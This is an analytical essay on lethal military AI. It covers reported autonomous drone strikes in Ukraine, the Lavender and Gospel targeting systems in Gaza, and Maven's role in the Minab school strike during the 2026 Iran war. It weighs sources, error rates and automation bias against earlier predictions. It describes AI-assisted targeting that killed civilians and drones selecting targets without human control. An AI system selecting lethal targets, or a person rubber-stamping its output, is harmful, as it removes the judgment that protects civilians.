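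The drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the line, then switched to a mode in which they searched for and attacked targets. Nobody could see their video or contact them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones later inspected the area, and he gave the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

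Kokhanovskyy is the only public source, and Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* reports that he was not present. The later inspection could show that soldiers were dead, but perhaps not what had killed them, because other weapons were presumably firing on the same stretch of front. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since he builds autonomous systems and, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), wants Ukraine to relax its rules on them. But those rules prohibit what he described, and it would be odd to invent such a test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The test probably took place, but it is less certain that it killed anyone.

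If his account is accurate, these were lethal autonomous weapons, because a person chose only the area and the drones selected which people in it to attack. Latiff's argument from intention is strongest against this kind of weapon. There may have been few civilians so close to the fighting, but drones that attack everything they detect would also attack a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender.

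Kokhanovskyy said Ukraine never used the method more widely. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping people in control is more effective.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 3 July 2026 Beskrestnov warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya in large numbers around the city of Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). Three days later, drones attacked a petrol station there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. In August the New York Times reported that the drone responsible had picked its final target without a pilot.

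Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, explains how Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators reached this conclusion. The Molniyas they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The one in the fatal drone was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images it used to navigate and read the code for the kinds of object it would attack. The Insider reports that the system had learned to recognise propane tanks.

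The code is the most important evidence, because only it indicates that the drone could select something to hit. The missing antenna and radio silence show that nobody was steering by radio, but that is also true of a missile that flies to stored coordinates. The public has to rely on Ukrainian officials for what the code contained. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. The case is still stronger than the one for the 2024 test, because it has physical evidence and does not depend on one man's account.

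But the drone did not choose the people it killed. Its operators had sent it to that petrol station, and the software was supposed to choose an aim point there, such as a tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Strictly speaking, a weapon that looks for fuel tanks is not a lethal autonomous weapon, because it does not select human targets, but it does fit the Pentagon's broader definition. The crash supports Latiff's doubt that these systems work as they should more than it supports his argument about intention, since a person had already decided to attack the petrol station.

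Claims that this strike was a "first" also vary. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports a broader belief among experts that these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. Yet CSIS had already written that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". CSIS also describes a May 2025 attack in which seven V2Us detected vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and then struck. V2Us recovered that summer still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

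Investigators may learn less from the next attack. They could read the Zaporizhzhia code only because Russia had not encrypted it, whereas Ukraine encrypts its drone software to prevent copying. Beskrestnov noted that a Molniya shot down in July had a circuit that would blow up the drone if anyone opened the cover. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that drones without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video. An army could then deny that a machine had chosen the target, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

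### Most drones still have pilots

Meduza reports that the two armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still required an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Some operations sound more autonomous than they were. When Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, people controlled the machines remotely.

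Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, but they may not last. Officials at Kokhanovskyy's press event said the government was discussing more flexible rules with defence companies. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. No deaths from those tests are publicly known, but the tests suggest that the policy restricts routine use more than experiments.

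There is also no firm evidence of true swarms, in which drones communicate, make decisions and adapt together. CSIS found only small experiments on the Ukrainian side. Since 2021 the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has advertised an aircraft that would direct up to ten smaller drones, but there is no public evidence that it has fielded one. The V2U comes closest to a true swarm. Six or seven of them can fly in formation, and if air defences destroy one, the others take evasive action and regroup. They may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, although CSIS says it cannot confirm this. The ten quadcopters of 2024 and the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia flew in groups, but nothing published shows that they coordinated their attacks.

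### How Latiff's predictions compare

Latiff and McCloskey's forecast about radio links has held up best. Jamming pushed both armies towards autonomy well before 2033, the start of the period they had in mind. Their phrase "veneer of human control" poorly describes most drone attacks in Ukraine, because a pilot using terminal guidance looks at a particular target and picks it.

Latiff's warning that autonomy would arrive unannounced also looks sound. The public didn't hear of the 2024 test for two years, and what is known about the V2U comes largely from wreckage. These facts support his warning better than official silence alone would.

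The prediction that armies of robots would do most of the fighting, which comes from a reviewer's paraphrase, is partly right. Drones now cause most of the casualties, and people increasingly fight by remote control. But Euromaidan Press estimates that about 39,300 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded in June 2026, so machines have not replaced soldiers at the front.

Latiff considered electronic warfare a greater danger than autonomy. In Ukraine, electronic warfare has also been a cheap defence, because a jammer can stop a drone without an expensive missile. Jamming does not stop autonomous drones, which Ukraine now has to shoot down, so his ranking looks doubtful.

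The 2013 article was right that low cost would bring large numbers, but Latiff's largest omission is the cheap, disposable drone. Volunteers developed the Molniya drone in garages from foam and plywood before the Russian state paid for mass production. The early version reportedly cost about $300, so the price of one Reaper, McCloskey's example of a bargain, would buy more than 45,000 of them. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and only about 400 Lancets, which are more sophisticated attack drones that cost around $50,000 each.

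Latiff wanted to contain the spread of these weapons, but their low price also makes that harder. The computer that runs the targeting software costs a few hundred dollars and has ordinary civilian uses. Nvidia says it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia and cannot track units that resellers pass on.

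## Gaza: whether human approval of targets has become a formality

Israeli officers order each air strike in Gaza, whereas a few drones in Ukraine have picked targets without a person. The dispute in Gaza is about how much the officers contribute to the choice of targets. The software they use proposes people and buildings to attack, so it is decision support rather than an autonomous weapon. Its use is still a closer test of the "veneer of human control" that Latiff and McCloskey predicted in 2013 than most drone attacks in Ukraine are. It also bears on Latiff's later worry that people who formally decide will decide badly.

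### How the systems work

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine published that April with its sister site Local Call. Its sources said that Lavender scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers feed the system data about known members. It finds characteristics they share, then searches for those in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people.

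In a book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, recommends building such a machine, though the book doesn't name Lavender. The suspicious signs it lists include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target, and a lower threshold produces a longer list.

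The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. According to RUSI, a London defence think tank, Israel's targeting directorate combines drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements, and the Gospel reportedly turns this material into targets. GRIP (2025) puts its output at up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to find about 50 a year. That compares a peak with an average, but even ten targets a day would be more than 70 times the old rate.

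A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks people already on a list, such as those Lavender has named, and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family's house. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the army used such tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

### What the officers described

The investigation relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and used AI to find targets. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, later said in +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources for a claim, and often four or five. He also said that his investigations focus on exposing war crimes and leave out most of what sources tell him.

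Some of the best-known figures have more support than others. Four officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, a number that one of them, "B.", called a peak. Only B. described spending 20 seconds on each check. Of the two officers who gave the number of civilians they could kill along with a junior militant, one said 15 and the other 20. Abraham says The New York Times later confirmed the figure of 20.

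According to the officers, the army decided after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, a step it had previously reserved for senior commanders. But it had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were. About two weeks into the war, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence, though they still had to confirm that each target was a man, because the militant groups have no women in their military wings. B. could do this by listening to a voice, and said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

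If Lavender marks 1,000 men, one officer spending 20 seconds on each can approve the whole list in about five and a half hours. If one selection in ten is wrong, 100 of the men are not militants, and checking that they are male will not reveal the mistakes. With a limit of 15 civilians per target, the army would accept up to 15,000 civilian deaths in attacks on the list, including up to 1,500 in attacks on the 100 men marked by mistake.

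Attacks did not necessarily kill as many people as the limit allowed. Gaza's health ministry recorded about 15,000 deaths of all kinds in the first six weeks of the war. If the air force bombed thousands of homes, as B. said, most of those attacks must have killed far fewer people than the limit.

The error rate may be too low. When targets ran short, officers lowered the threshold, which probably raised the error rate above what the original check had found. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said they had trained it partly on data about civil defence workers, whom they counted loosely as Hamas operatives. Lavender also identified people partly by their phones, and B. said the army often bombed a son or brother to whom a militant had given his phone.

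The officers also disagree about how long this lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, which would mean it was ending just as Lavender received general approval. Abraham says that, apart from the estimate of civilian deaths, checking that the target was a man was the only supervision for "many, many months". If the shorter period is correct, Lavender led to far fewer deaths than the figure of 37,000 suggests.

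### The Israeli military's reply

The military rejected the account at once. In a statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said it does not use AI to pick out militants or estimate who might be one, and denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

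The Israeli military (IDF) gives a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024). Under its procedures, an analyst must independently examine anything the software suggests, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage in that case. Neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the only basis for a target. The IDF says the tools make analysts better informed and reduce mistakes.

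Much of the IDF's response does not address what the officers said. The IDF denies that its systems select targets autonomously, but the officers said that people approved the targets with barely a look. It also explains what its rules require, which doesn't show how the officers acted in practice. Both accounts could be true if the officers broke the rules, but they say they were following instructions.

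The officers' and the IDF's accounts contradict each other on two points. The officers described fixed limits on civilian deaths for a whole class of targets, but the IDF says it assesses every strike individually. The IDF also denies using AI to predict who is a militant. A 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre counts against that denial. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in Gaza in May 2021. He added that people make the decisions.

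### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, uses a classified list of dead militants. By May 2025, Israel believed it had killed about 8,900 militants. That is less than a quarter of the 37,000 people Lavender had reportedly marked, so most of the people it marked were not recorded as dead militants. The 83% covers deaths in ground fighting as well as air strikes, and it appears to count everyone killed who is not on the classified list as a civilian. Loose rules or poor identification could each produce such a figure, so it can't show which was to blame.

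+972 Magazine reported in a June 2025 investigation that the army was using an algorithm to declare neighbourhoods empty of residents before bombing them, and that it knew the algorithm was inaccurate. The strikes had killed hundreds of civilians within weeks. If this is right, commanders chose to act on results they had reason to distrust.

Technology suppliers have disclosed little about targeting. +972 reported that large companies stored Israeli surveillance data that the army used to plan air strikes, and in 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit. Storage on that scale makes it more plausible that Israel could score a whole population, but it is not evidence of how carefully officers checked the results.

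### Worn-down judgment or permissive orders

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is reason to doubt it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* lists it among the likely reasons for such short reviews, along with fatigue and pressure to approve many targets. Some of the testimony fits this explanation. B. said the machine "did it coldly", and that this made the killing easier. Another officer said they treated mistakes statistically, so nobody needed to be sure about any one person.

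But automation bias best explains why an officer who is supposed to check a target doesn't. These officers said the army had told them they didn't have to check, so the 20-second reviews were mostly the result of that instruction. Commanders may have trusted the software too much when they gave the instruction, but they knew about the 10% error rate and accepted it. One officer defended the decision by saying that verifying a junior militant was not worth the time.

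Other choices that made the bombing so deadly did not depend on Lavender. Commanders set the limits on civilian deaths and allowed attacks on family homes. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save expensive ones. For comparison, US General Peter Gersten recalled that in the war against Islamic State the limit for a strike targeting a low-level commander was typically zero, and that Gersten himself needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

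Still, Abraham argues that the army could not have marked tens of thousands of people without AI, and an order to bomb every junior militant would have had little effect without a list of them. The length of the list also affected how officers behaved. One said that if they called off an attack, they moved to the next target, because "the targets never end". Another added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative when the pace of strikes fell, and later thought it a serious decision for someone of his rank. The testimony therefore suggests that permissive orders were the main cause of the harm, and that software greatly increased the number of people they applied to. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes two critics who go further, arguing that the purpose of such systems is "target expansion, not refinement".

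B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is a version of Deptula's argument for autonomous weapons. However, another officer thought the policy on civilian deaths contained "an element of revenge", and using software that feels no anger does little to protect civilians if angry people set its limits.

Israeli records could settle much of this. Time-stamped logs would show how long officers spent on each target and how often they rejected one. If the software weakened their judgment, rejections should have become rarer as the lists grew, even while the rules stayed the same. If orders were responsible, approvals and civilian deaths should have risen when commanders loosened the limits, including for targets analysts had found without Lavender. Investigators would also need the dated orders, a history of who changed the threshold,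 and the results of the original accuracy check. The IDF's explanation does not include any of these records.

### The Iran war and the Minab school

The United States relied on decision-support software in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said that Palantir's Maven Smart System identified priority targets and helped choose weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before.

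On that first day, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that some analysts had noticed the change but the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

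People familiar with the strike disagree about AI's role. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blame people and outdated information. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources said Maven had recommended the site and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Both accounts could be true, since Maven could have passed on an old human error that nobody had time to catch. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision, but that person may have seen only the same false record.

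Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gutted a programme for preventing civilian deaths, although every top commander he polled wanted to keep it. Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the school site, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by 23 October.
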